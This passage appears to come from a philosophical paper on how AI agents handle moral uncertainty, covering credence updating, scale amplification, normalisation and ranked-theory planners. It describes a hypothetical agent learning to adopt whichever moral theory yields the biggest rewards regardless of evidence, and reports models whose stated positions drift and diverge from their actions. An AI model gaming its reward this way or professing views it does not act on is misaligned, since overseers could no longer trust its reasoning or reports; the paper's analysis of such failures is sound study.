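Ecoffet and Lehman hope that agents will one day update their own credences and perhaps derive new theories. They show that designers can change an agent's credences without retraining it if they have trained it on many different credences. If the agent could change its own credences, what it learned would depend on what its designers rewarded.

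Suppose an AI agent's designers reward it for the expected choiceworthiness of its actions, calculated with its current credences. In the running case, refraining earns 8. If the agent moves all its credence to the utilitarian view, killing earns 30, and if it then amplifies that view 1,000 times, killing earns 30,000. The agent would learn to believe whichever theory has the largest numbers, whatever the evidence. The designers could prevent this by calculating the reward with credences that the agent can't change. But the agent would then get no reward for improving its theories, so the designers would need some other way to teach it to respond to moral evidence.

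A language model's views can also drift when nobody is trying to change them. Geng and colleagues had models read long texts on political subjects, after which Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. They also found that a model's statements and actions could shift by different amounts. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases but its choice of action in 40%. MacAskill and colleagues assumed a decision-maker who knows her own theories, but the theories such a model professes may not reliably indicate which ones it acts on.

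### What the safeguards give up

If developers fix the list of theories, the credences and the scale before they know which cases the system will face, nobody can tailor them to a case, and a user can't add a theory halfway through a conversation. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly recommends that AI systems that help people think through moral problems should work from pre-established values instead of principles the user provides. This stops users from gaming the system, but developers still can. A developer who multiplies all of utilitarianism's choiceworthiness values by 4 can predict which way most cases will go without knowing what they are. Fixing the list also prevents the system from learning between revisions, so if a user shows it that its list rests on a mistake, it has to keep acting on the mistake until the next one.

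Limiting credence in large amplifications allows the system to keep a common scale. Suppose no version amplified k times may have more than 1/k² of a view's credence. A single amplified version then raises the view's expected amplification by at most (k − 1)/k², which is largest when k is 2 and comes to 1/4. In the running case, the argument for killing rises from 6 to at most 7.5, and refraining still wins with 8. But if the author adds two versions, with k = 2 and k = 3, and gives them the maximum of 1/4 and 1/9, the expected amplification is

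(1 − 1/4 − 1/9) × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/9 × 3 ≈ 1.47

and killing wins by 8.8 to 8. A limit on each entry therefore fails against someone who can add entries. The developers would do better to limit the view's expected amplification directly, since this figure does not depend on how the author divides the versions.

Even that limit only works if the developers have already agreed on the ordinary version, because an author who writes the deontological penalty as −10 from the start would not count as amplifying anything. The limit can also rule out reasonable beliefs. If Sophie becomes certain of kinship utilitarianism, she needs an expected amplification of 3. With a limit of 1.25, the system has to treat her as mistaken about the stakes, whatever her reasons.

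Normalising makes amplification harmless, but it also makes each theory's scale depend on which options are listed. When Ecoffet and Lehman added the doomsday option, variance voting often left the trolley on course where it had previously diverted it, even though neither theory would ever choose doomsday. A simplified calculation, which normalises over the options in a single decision, shows why. If X is 5 and there are only two options, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 50%. Doomsday scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, so adding it raises the standard deviations of their scores to about 140 and 4.5. Diverting is then better by 4/140 = 0.029 on the utilitarian theory and worse by 1/4.5 = 0.22 on the deontological one, so the agent diverts only if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds about 89%.

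The agent could ignore any option that every theory ranks below some alternative. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, the doomsday option would count again as soon as someone added a theory that favoured it, however little credence that theory had. On the figures above, a theory with 0.1% credence could stop an agent with 80% credence in utilitarianism from diverting the trolley. Developers could prevent this by fixing the set of options the system normalises over in advance, but they would have to guess which situations it will meet.

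Normalising also removes real differences in stakes, and merging theories can then change the verdict, as it can under any rule that ignores amplification. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that discards even more information about stakes. Its users rank the theories, and any concern of a higher-ranked theory overrides all concerns of lower-ranked ones. Nobody can influence this planner by inflating a theory's numbers. But if a rule against stealing ranks first, the planner will let any number of people die rather than steal insulin, so whoever writes the ranking has the influence that a theory's author might have had by choosing its scale.
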